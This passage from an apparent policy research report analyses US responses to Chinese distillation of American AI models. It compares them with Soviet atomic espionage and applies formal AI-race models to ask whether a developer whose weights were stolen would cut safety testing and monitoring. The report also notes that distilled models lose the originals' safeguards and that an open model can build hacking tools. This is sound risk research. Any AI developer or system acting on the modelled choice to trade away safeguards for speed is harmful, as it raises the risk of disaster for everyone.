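The measure most likely to slow the accused companies restricts their access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese developers had been avoiding export controls by renting such chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, has described China's lack of advanced chips as the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI, according to Just Security.

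Copying probably did not cause the rule. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, welcomed it, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" and protected America's lead, but he did not mention distillation. The United States was restricting China's access to chips long before this dispute, though it had relaxed its policy on some of them in January 2026. The copying did give supporters of chip controls another argument, because distilling a model on a large scale also takes advanced chips, as Anthropic had pointed out in February.

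A similar rule might do less against a state that had stolen weights. The state would be very unlikely to put a secret copy in a rented data centre abroad, where the owner or a foreign intelligence agency might find it. The rule would affect the state indirectly, because Chinese companies that couldn't rent chips abroad would compete with it for chips in China.

Four days after the rule, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China released a report on Chinese models. They had investigated for seven months why American companies use these models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, as their main examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairmen concluded that the models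 were spreading because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that much of China's apparent progress relied on abilities extracted from American models.

They also cited an American developer's September report that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download the Zhipu model, so at least for hacking, the example supports Banerjee's point that stolen weights are worth less when open models are nearly as capable.

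Zhipu's case also shows the limits of the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu has since produced one of the strongest open models in the world, and according to the agencies, it was still distilling American models in 2026.

### The measures by kind

| Kind of measure | Done so far | Threatened or proposed |
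|---|---|---|
| Technical defence | Account bans, detection, stricter customer checks, less revealing answers | Fuller sharing among developers under clearer antitrust guidance |
| Public accusation | Anthropic in February, the White House in April and July, three agencies in September, House chairmen in November | An official list of attackers with yearly updates |
| Denial of chips | The November rule on remote access | Entity List designation of the accused companies |
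| Law | A House committee's approval of one bill | Power to freeze attackers' assets |
| Diplomacy | Warnings to other governments and a formal message to Beijing | A joint strategy with allies on detection |

The government was quickest to take the steps that had the fewest drawbacks for it. At least three times in under five months, it accused Chinese companies of copying American models, but as of October it had not carried out Bessent's threat to put companies on the Entity List. One possible reason is the trade truce with China, under which Washington had suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. New designations might have put the truce at risk. Another possible reason is the burden on American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to a listed company, and full sanctions would raise awkward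 legal questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese models.

Existing criminal law is also poorly suited to distillation. According to Just Security, it is an open question whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. Because the copiers used false accounts, prosecutors could charge them with unauthorised access to computers, but could rarely arrest anyone in China. A legal case over stolen weights would be much easier to make, because the developer keeps weights secret and a thief has to break in or recruit an insider, but arresting anyone in China would still be difficult.

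### Did anyone call for speed or fewer safeguards?

The main statements in this dispute do not cite copying as a reason to build faster or test less, as might be expected if copying feeds a race. Anthropic asked in February for "rapid, coordinated action", meaning better detection, shared intelligence and government support. NSTM-4's four commitments and the agencies' advice to developers all aim to stop or punish the copying. Anthropic and the White House both complained that distilled models lose the safeguards of the originals, which would be an awkward complaint to make while arguing for weaker safeguards at home.

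Some official documents come closer to linking the copying to a faster AI race. In June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Putting the two orders together doesn't show that theft was a reason for the faster adoption, and using AI faster is different from building it faster. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the House chairmen put "Build the American Alternative" first among their recommendations, ahead of penalising the copiers. They were calling for more building, partly because of the copying,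 but they wanted a cheap American model that companies could run themselves instead of depending on Chinese ones. That need not mean a faster race at the frontier.

Public statements are weak evidence of whether China has made American developers rush. The developers were already competing hard with each other, so any extra haste would be difficult to see from outside. A company that shortened its safety tests because a rival was catching up would also have little reason to announce it.

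The two governments kept talking despite the accusations. The April memorandum came three weeks before a planned meeting in Beijing between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that it could complicate the visit. By the time Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, he had been to Beijing himself, as the South China Morning Post had reported. Such visits don't show whether the copying made either side more or less willing to discuss limits on AI.

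### Where the comparison breaks down

Distillation happens gradually, and Anthropic watched it build up over millions of exchanges. A government that discovers a weight theft learns of the whole loss at once, and officials may demand an answer the same day. The slow response in 2026, when two months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and the first White House memorandum, may therefore be a poor guide to how people would behave under that pressure.

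Distillation also causes only a partial loss, and Anthropic could act to reduce it without waiting for the government. After a weight theft, the same defences would not affect the copy the thief already has. The government would have to choose among the measures with greater downsides, which it mostly refrained from using in 2026.

A third difference is that distillation is deniable. Developers routinely distill their own models, so Chinese companies can say they did nothing unusual. They can also point out that their accusers trained models on other people's writing, often without permission. The agencies did not claim that Beijing directed the copying. An intelligence service caught taking a frontier model's weights would have no such excuse, so Washington would find it easier to justify sanctions or a harsher response.

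All three differences suggest that the United States would probably respond more strongly to a weight theft than it has to distillation. But the need for secrecy could weaken that response. Anthropic was able to publish its evidence in February because it came from the company's own customer records. If the proof of a weight theft came from an informant, the US government might have to avoid public accusation, the measure it used most freely in 2026.

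## What did the United States do after its atomic secrets were stolen?

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s is the best documented case of a state discovering that a rival had stolen its most important technology. American leaders learned of it in two stages, in September 1945 and February 1950. In 1945 and 1946 they responded with secrecy and an offer of international control of atomic energy. In 1950 they began preparing to mass-produce the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. The diaries, FBI memoranda and secret orders are now open, so historians can often establish who knew what on a given day.

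The spies passed on information more like algorithmic secrets than weights. Soviet scientists received descriptions of how to enrich uranium and assemble a bomb, but they still had to find the uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and they did not test a bomb until 1949. By contrast, a state with stolen weights and enough chips could start running the model within days.

### Gouzenko, Nunn May and the secrecy law

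On 5 September 1945, three days after Japan formally surrendered, a cipher clerk named Igor Gouzenko left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa with documents about Soviet spying in Canada. A week later, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover sent President Harry Truman an urgent message about him. Gouzenko claimed that Stalin had made the atomic bomb the "Number One Project" of Soviet espionage, according to CrimeReads.

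The documents exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian part of the wartime bomb project. May had given a Soviet officer samples of two kinds of uranium and written a report on everything he knew about atomic energy. He had visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times, so he understood some of the problems of making plutonium. British police arrested him in March 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

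The spy scandal became public that February, while Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), describes Senator Brien McMahon's original bill as a "much freer, less secret" plan under civilian control. Over the spring, senators tightened the bill and changed its section on the "dissemination" of information to one on its "control". The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put almost everything about making bombs, bomb material or nuclear power into a new category of "restricted data". Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act also ended the exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, America's partner in building the bomb.

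The Nuclear Museum attributes the break with Britain to Nunn May. The scandal helped the supporters of secrecy, but it was probably not the only cause. Most members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 to share the work, and McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

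Cutting off Britain did little to stop the Soviet Union, which already had what it most needed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in June 1945. He moved to Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, in mid-1946 and went on spying there. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, said in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that it knew of no successful atomic spying against the United States after mid-1946, only of breaches in the British programme.

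The United States did not respond to Gouzenko by building bombs faster. Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and in 1947 the country had only 13 bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb. American leaders knew the Soviets were stealing their secrets but believed they had a long lead.

### Why the Baruch plan failed

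In June 1946, four months after the spy scandal broke, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's appointed negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up.

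R. Gordon Arneson, who served on the American delegation, discussed the Baruch Plan's failure in a Truman Library interview, *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990). He thought the Soviet Union objected mainly to inspection and to foreign ownership of its facilities. He noted that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later admitted inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto was easy for Soviet diplomats to attack, but Arneson doubted that Moscow really cared about the veto. He believed Stalin would have rejected any enforceable agreement.

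Arneson took part in the negotiations on the American side, and he plays down the reasons Soviet leaders had for suspicion. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its monopoly during the transition and its knowledge of how to build a bomb afterwards. Arneson did concede that the United States itself would have found the plan hard to live with. British officials called it perfectionist. They were also hiding their own weapons programme, which they disclosed to the State Department in March 1948 through Donald Maclean, a diplomat who was spying for the Soviet Union.

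Espionage probably played a small part in the failure. Washington made the offer despite the exposure of Soviet spying. The stolen designs made the offer less attractive to Stalin, because they gave him more reason to expect that he could end the American monopoly himself. But he had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and he was unlikely to admit foreign inspectors in any case.

After the Fuchs case broke in 1950, Truman told a press conference on 9 February that he saw no need for a new approach to Moscow and no reason to change the Baruch plan, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In Congress, McMahon proposed a $50 billion programme of aid for the world, including the Soviet Union, in return for control of atomic weapons. Other members had started to speculate about an ultimatum or a preventive war, according to a *Newsweek* passage reprinted in the Otago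 Daily Times' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950).

### From the Soviet test to Truman's decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history, the monitoring system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all from natural causes, and the CIA had recently estimated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the test on 23 September. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that the Soviet news agency replied that there had been large-scale blasting for construction.

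The test started an argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to ignite the fusion of light ones, and it can be a thousand times as powerful. American physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a workable design. In October 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members, made the first recorded recommendation to go ahead, according to McGeorge Bundy in The New York Review of Books.

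At the end of that month the commission's scientific advisers met under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. In its report the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked for more production of bomb material but opposed a crash programme for the Super. All eight members present opposed the programme, though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected mainly that it would kill civilians on a vast scale, and they believed that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. Most also wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", wanted to invite other countries to join such a promise.

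The commission was split. In a November memorandum, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it told Truman that the weapon could obliterate 100 square miles or more. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the military advantages "decisively outweigh" any moral objections. Truman passed the question to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman.

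The three men reported on 31 January 1950, and Truman approved their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. He ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue at least as far as a test, at an expected cost of $100–200 million, and announced the decision that day. He left open how fast the work should go. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the most detailed account of these months, calls the decision "virtually inevitable" given Truman's leanings, the pressure from Congress and his respect for Acheson's judgment.

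### Who knew about Fuchs, and when?

American codebreakers reading old Soviet telegrams had found signs of a spy in the British team, and by September 1949 the FBI suspected Fuchs. It passed the lead to Britain. Fuchs signed a confession in London on 27 January 1950, four days before Truman's decision. The police arrested him on 2 February, and the news became public the next day.

Several accounts assume that Fuchs's confession influenced Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* portrays the three committee members tensely discussing, before they voted, what Fuchs might have told Moscow. An article for Oxford University Press (2013) reports that Truman learned of the confession days before his decision. The physicist Herbert York wrote that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal all knew of it by 31 January.

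Galison and Bernstein reject this version because they found no evidence from the time to support York's claim and a good deal against it. An FBI memorandum shows that Truman learned about Fuchs on 1 February, the day after his announcement. Lilienthal's diary is even harder to reconcile with *Time*'s story. In an entry dated 2 February, he wrote that "the roof fell in today" when Strauss told him about Fuchs. He had sat on the committee of three, so he would have heard any discussion of Fuchs on 31 January. *Time* also reported that he voted against the bomb, whereas Galison and Bernstein describe a unanimous recommendation that he joined reluctantly.

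The surviving records are consistent, and they make it very unlikely that Fuchs's exposure caused the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. However, Hoover and his senior staff knew about the suspicions about him before 31 January, and a private warning to someone in the White House could have left no trace.

### The secret order of 10 March

Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, so officials feared that he had given away its secrets too. Strauss told Hoover that the case would strengthen Truman's position and make other scientists more careful about what they said in public. Senator Millard Tydings estimated that Fuchs had saved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme "perhaps a year or more".

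Oppenheimer thought there had been almost nothing useful to steal. He told officials on 27 February that if the Russians had made progress with Fuchs's information, "they were marvelous indeed". He was right that the design Fuchs knew would not work, but the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov wrote in 1996 that material Fuchs handed over in 1948 prompted Moscow to expand its hydrogen bomb research.

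In mid-February Brigadier General Herbert Loper argued in a Defense Department memorandum that the Soviet Union might already be producing hydrogen bombs. On 24 February the Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, without waiting to find out whether such a bomb was possible.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that the exposure of the theft "definitely influenced" the March order, and quotes the physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, on the irony that a Soviet spy had helped bring it about. Galison and Bernstein agree that fear of what Fuchs had revealed pushed Truman, but they also point to a bleak new military assessment of what atomic bombing of the Soviet Union could achieve. Another historian, David Rosenberg, considers such assessments central to Truman's thinking.

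The order did not quickly produce a bomb. Los Alamos moved to a six-day week that March, but calculations soon showed that Teller's design would probably fail. The design also needed a large amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in the same reactors as plutonium, so building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or more atomic bombs. By late 1950 most work on the Super had stopped. The project recovered only when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design in early 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952, and the explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

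The officials who responded to Fuchs's exposure by speeding up were mainly those who already wanted the hydrogen bomb, and few opponents changed their minds. Strauss hoped to win over the physicist Hans Bethe by showing him parts of Fuchs's confession, but Bethe refused to work on the bomb until after the Korean War began in June. Public opinion moved away from racing. At the end of January, Americans were almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with Moscow before going ahead with the bomb. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control first and 23 per cent did not, though most expected the attempt to fail.

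Fuchs's arrest did more immediate damage to American relations with Britain. During 1949 the two governments had been discussing a return to fuller atomic cooperation, but the talks collapsed after the arrest. They did not fully resume exchanging weapons information until 1958.

### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of the time saved by espionage range from a few months to about two years:

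| Source | Estimate | Whose spying |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, November 1950 | One to two years | Fuchs |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, April 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Nunn May, David Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo |
| Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | About two years, "according to some estimates" | Western scientists as a group |
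| David Holloway, historian of the Soviet bomb, 1995 | Months or even years | Soviet espionage in general |

Dean gave his figure in a magazine interview, summarised in the newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). The Joint Committee explained its reasoning in more detail. The United States had built three plants to enrich uranium, each using a different process, before finding that one process was far better than the others. Fuchs had worked on the best process, so his information allowed Soviet scientists to skip the other two. The committee also argued that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Russians had learned by the end of 1945, the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead.

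These early estimates came from people who did not know the full extent of the theft. The committee listed Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, among the spies, although nobody had shown that he spied before he left. It left out Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who had passed on the plutonium bomb's design and was never charged. Another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, remained unknown to the public for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Additional spies did not necessarily save the Soviets more time, because several of them reported the same things. Duplicate reports still helped the Soviets check that nobody was feeding them false information.

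The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a wartime letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, wrote that espionage had allowed his team to "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". But Soviet scientists were capable of building a bomb themselves, and for several years a shortage of uranium held them back more than a shortage of knowledge. Holloway, who had access to Soviet sources, judges in *Stalin and the Bomb* that they could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) adds that the West had shown little inclination to exploit its monopoly, which makes it harder to say how much harm losing it early did.

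### The theft against the build-up

According to declassified government figures, the American stockpile grew from 50 bombs in 1948 to 170 in 1949, 299 in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. The researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimate that the Soviet Union had one bomb in 1949, 25 in 1951 and 120 in 1953.

For a rough estimate, suppose espionage saved the Soviet Union two years, and its stockpile would otherwise have grown the same way but two years later. It would then have had about 25 bombs in 1953 instead of 120, so the theft gave it about 95 more. By comparison, the American stockpile grew by about 1,000 bombs in the four years after the Soviet test.

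Much of that growth would have happened anyway. The United States was already adding about 120 bombs a year in 1949, and at that rate it would have had about 650 in 1953. It actually had about 500 more than that, which is still about five times the Soviet gain. But American designers had learned from tests in 1948 how to get more bombs from the same material, and this accounts for some of the extra 500.

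Counting bombs up to 1953 also misses the main results of the decisions made in 1950. According to the Nuclear Museum, the government asked the chemical company DuPont in July 1950 to build and run a new site for making plutonium and tritium, and the site's first reactor did not start until December 1953. The US stockpile passed 18,000 weapons in 1960. The build-up that followed the Soviet bomb was therefore far larger than anything the Soviet Union gained directly from its spies, though that doesn't show that the theft caused it.

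### What drove the build-up?

| Decision | Did Truman know of the Soviet test? | Did he know about Fuchs? | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1949: expand production of bomb material | Yes | No | Military requests from before the test |
| 31 January 1950: pursue the hydrogen bomb | Yes | Almost certainly not | Congress, the Joint Chiefs, the Communist victory in China |
| 10 March 1950: prepare to produce it | Yes | Yes | Bleak assessments of atomic bombing |
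| October 1950 and January 1952: build many more plants | Yes | Yes | The Korean War |

The timing of the American response fits the Soviet test much better than the exposure of the spies. Galison and Bernstein note that the hydrogen bomb became a major issue for American scientists only after the test. On the day he approved the bomb, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. His order, quoted at the start of that paper, called for the review "in the light of the probable fission bomb capability" of the Soviet Union and its possible hydrogen bomb, and did not mention espionage.

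Other historians put more weight on the Cold War as a whole. York opens *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* with the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin, both in 1948, and Mao's victory in China in 1949. On this view, Truman's government was already alarmed, and the Soviet test confirmed its fears. The largest expansions of production came after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and Congress became willing to pay for them.

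Those who wanted the hydrogen bomb also believed that the Soviet Union would build one whatever the United States did. Arneson recalled that he and the other State Department officials involved felt they had no real choice. Bundy regretted that Truman had decided without any public debate, but he found no sign that Soviet leaders had hesitated over their own hydrogen bomb. If they would have gone ahead regardless, American restraint would mainly have changed the pace of the arms race.

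Of the four decisions, only the March order owed much to the discovery of the theft, and it had other causes too. The theft may have mattered more than its discovery, because it helped the Soviet programme. If espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, the test that alarmed Washington would have come in 1950 or 1951 without it. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr also doubt that Stalin would have approved the invasion of South Korea without a bomb. If they are right, the theft contributed to the war that prompted funding for the largest part of the build-up. Their argument is hard to test, because Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including Mao's victory and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea in 1949.

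Both routes are direct effects of the theft, because they depend on the Soviet Union using what it stole, not on the United States discovering the theft. If the codebreakers had never identified Fuchs, Truman would still have faced a Soviet bomb in September 1949, and he would probably have made the same announcement on 31 January 1950.

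## Would the developer speed up to restore its lead?

A developer that has lost its lead can speed up by putting more into research, such as by hiring staff, buying chips or moving chips from serving customers to training. It can also race, by testing less, monitoring less or cancelling a planned pause. No developer is publicly known to have faced this choice after its weights were stolen. In the closest historical case, the 1950 order to prepare for hydrogen bomb production, a government made the decision. Most of the arguments therefore come from formal models, with some evidence from developers' own rules for what happens when a rival catches up.

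### How a lead pays for safety

The best-known model of a race to build powerful AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each competing team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

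A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader is ahead by Δ and its safety is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1, which means it takes no precautions when it has no lead.

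Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. For two teams with enmity, e, at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own team's, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. Teams that know each other's capabilities take the most risk when those capabilities are close. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking, these teams can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. But in this model, teams are never less safe when they know nothing.

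### A theft in numbers

Suppose the victim's capability is 1.4, the rival's is 1.0 and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so the victim's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If the rival then steals the victim's model, the rival's capability rises to 1.4, and both sides know it. The gap and the victim's safety both fall to zero, so disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider theft or mistaken beliefs, but their payoffs can be applied to both. If the victim hasn't noticed the theft, it still sets its safety at 0.8, and a thief that expects this can win by setting its own just below that. If the victim wrongly believes its weights were stolen, it cuts its safety to zero even though the rival is still 0.4 behind.

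| Case | Victim's safety | Who finishes first | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.8 | Victim | 20% |
| Theft, discovered | 0 | Either | 100% |
| Theft, never discovered | 0.8 | Thief | Just over 20% |
| False alarm | 0 | Victim | 100% |

In this example, the theft itself changes who wins but adds little risk. Nearly all the extra danger comes from the victim's belief that its weights were stolen, and a false alarm is as dangerous as a real theft. The victim would even be better off not knowing about a theft. The race was worth 0.8 to it before the theft, and is worth about 0.4 if the thief wins unnoticed and nothing if both sides race without precautions.

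In the model, an undiscovered theft looks fairly safe only because the thief wants to avoid disaster as much as the victim does and gives up no more safety than it must to win. A real thief might remove the stolen AI's safeguards for military reasons, or might not know how to make later versions safe.

Disaster is certain also because the model is simple. Each team chooses once and cannot negotiate, and the smallest lead decides the winner. In practice the victim would keep its staff, data and perhaps its algorithmic secrets. If those preserved a gap of 0.2, its safety would be 0.4 and the chance of disaster 60 per cent. The direction of the predicted fall in safety is more believable than its size. A theft could also make the two sides more hostile. If this raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, a victim that somehow kept its whole 0.4 lead would still cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.5.

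### When a small lead does not settle the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model that drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It covers states introducing a powerful and dangerous military technology. The paper calls a race more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

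For example, suppose two rivals are level and both completely safe. Each has an even chance of winning, so with the payoffs used above, each has an expected value of 0.75. One of them then considers cutting its safety to 0.9 to get ahead. In a decisive race, the cut might raise its chance of winning to 95 per cent, and its expected value would rise to 0.88. In a less decisive race, the cut might raise its chance of winning to only 55 per cent, and its expected value would fall to 0.72.

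Some people think a model slightly better than its rivals could soon automate AI research, so they see a decisive race in which a few weeks matter. Those who expect developers to keep catching up with each other have much less reason to give up safety for a few weeks' lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also depart from the earlier model's result that ignorance is always safest. In their model, learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, because states compete harder when they discover they are close and less when they discover they are far apart. The discovery of a theft is nearly always news that a rival is close, so both models imply that it raises the risk. They differ more on how to handle a false alarm. In the later model, evidence that the rival is still far behind could calm the victim, which gives investigators and intelligence agencies a reason to find out quickly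 how close the rival is.

Theft may also make the thief more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. In this model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Theft lets it catch up quickly, so it may deploy sooner. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, includes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a rival that gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can be impossible if the gap between the two is too small, and a theft closes that gap.

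There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove unsafe development in a laboratory game. Theft only brings the leading developer level with the thief, so the experiment applies best to a developer that expects the thief to overtake it. Players in a laboratory game also don't answer to a board, a regulator or a safety team.

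### Why rivals work hardest when they are level

Economists who study patent races look at how much effort firms put in, but not at safety. According to *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), Grossman and Shapiro (1987) and Harris and Vickers (1987) extended an earlier one-stage model to races with two stages. Both pairs found that the leader tends to work harder than the follower, and that both firms increase their efforts when the follower catches up.

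A firm has more reason to speed up when more depends on the next step. Suppose two firms are competing for a patent worth 100, and each is one step away. Whoever takes that step first gets the patent and the other gets nothing, so the step is worth 100 to each firm.

If one firm is a step behind, taking the next step only brings it level. Being level is worth less than 50, say 30, because both firms then spend heavily to win. The next step is therefore worth 30 to the follower, the difference between drawing level and losing, and 70 to the leader, the difference between winning outright and being caught. Both firms have less reason to work than they would if they were level.

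A theft moves both sides from the second situation to the first. The value of the next step rises from 70 to 100 for the victim and from 30 to 100 for the thief, so on these numbers the thief's motivation increases more. The victim's motivation increases only if the victim discovers the theft, while the thief's increases either way.

The theory applies less well to AI because it depends on there being a finishing line. When firms are level but still have many steps to go, they have less at stake in the next one. A developer that believes AI will soon do most AI research may think the line is close, while one that expects decades of gradual improvement would have less reason to suddenly work harder. A developer could also work harder without being reckless, for example by working longer hours while keeping all its safety tests.

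### What speed is worth if the next model can be stolen too

In all these models, the winner keeps what it has built. A developer that has just had an AI model stolen has reason to doubt that it would. If the thief can steal the next one too, speeding up also gives the thief better AI models.

Suppose a developer's next model will be six months ahead of the thief's best, and the thief has a 70 per cent chance of stealing it. The developer's expected lead is 30 per cent of six months, or 1.8 months. If it rushes and builds a model eight months ahead, with the same chance of theft, its expected lead rises to 2.4 months. If it instead spends a month on security, so that the model is only five months ahead but the chance of theft falls to 20 per cent, its expected lead is four months. Even if the security work cuts the chance of theft only to 50 per cent, the expected lead is 2.5 months, slightly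 more than from rushing.

Speeding up can be the better choice if a second theft is unlikely. With a 20 per cent chance of theft, rushing would preserve 6.4 months of the lead on average, while improving security first would preserve at most five because of the delay. The developer should therefore try to learn how the thief got in. Speed may be better if the thief used a single careless contractor who has since left, but if nobody can explain the theft, the developer should expect another.

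Improving security also takes time. American developers are at or near SL3 at best, and to stop a leading intelligence service they would have to rebuild networks, vet staff and redesign how researchers access the weights, which no company could do in a month. A developer under pressure might make a few quick repairs and return to work on the next model, because it can measure the model's progress every week but may never learn whether a defence worked.

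Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each kind of dangerous capability and, in most cases, also weighs the "costs to innovation". For a model that could greatly help cyberattacks, the company considers levels above an enhanced SL2 probably not worth those costs. For a model that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, it recommends SL4, even though this may substantially hold back innovation. Google DeepMind would therefore accept the biggest delay for the model most useful for racing, though it adds that the whole field must do the same.

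The possibility of repeated theft also matters for governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that must either pause work on superintelligence or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its title suggests that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. One of its variables is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for spill-overs to the loser. Theft is a very large spill-over, so a state that cannot protect its models has less to gain from winning and less reason to accept the 15 per cent risk.

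### How much faster could it go?

A frontier developer has probably already bought most of the chips it can get and hired many of the researchers it wants. New chips ordered after a theft would take months to arrive, and building data centres to hold them could take years. New staff would need training from the people already trying to work faster. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system in the 1960s, warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

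The quickest source of extra computing power is the chips that serve customers. Moving them to research would cost the developer revenue and might send customers to a competitor. A developer that feared for its survival, or had a government willing to pay, could still do it. This would speed up research without reducing safety, unless safety researchers also used those chips and lost their share.

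If developers are already at their limit, a big acceleration is unlikely. But a developer that cannot find more chips or staff can only save time by doing less of something, and safety work is one of the few things left to cut.

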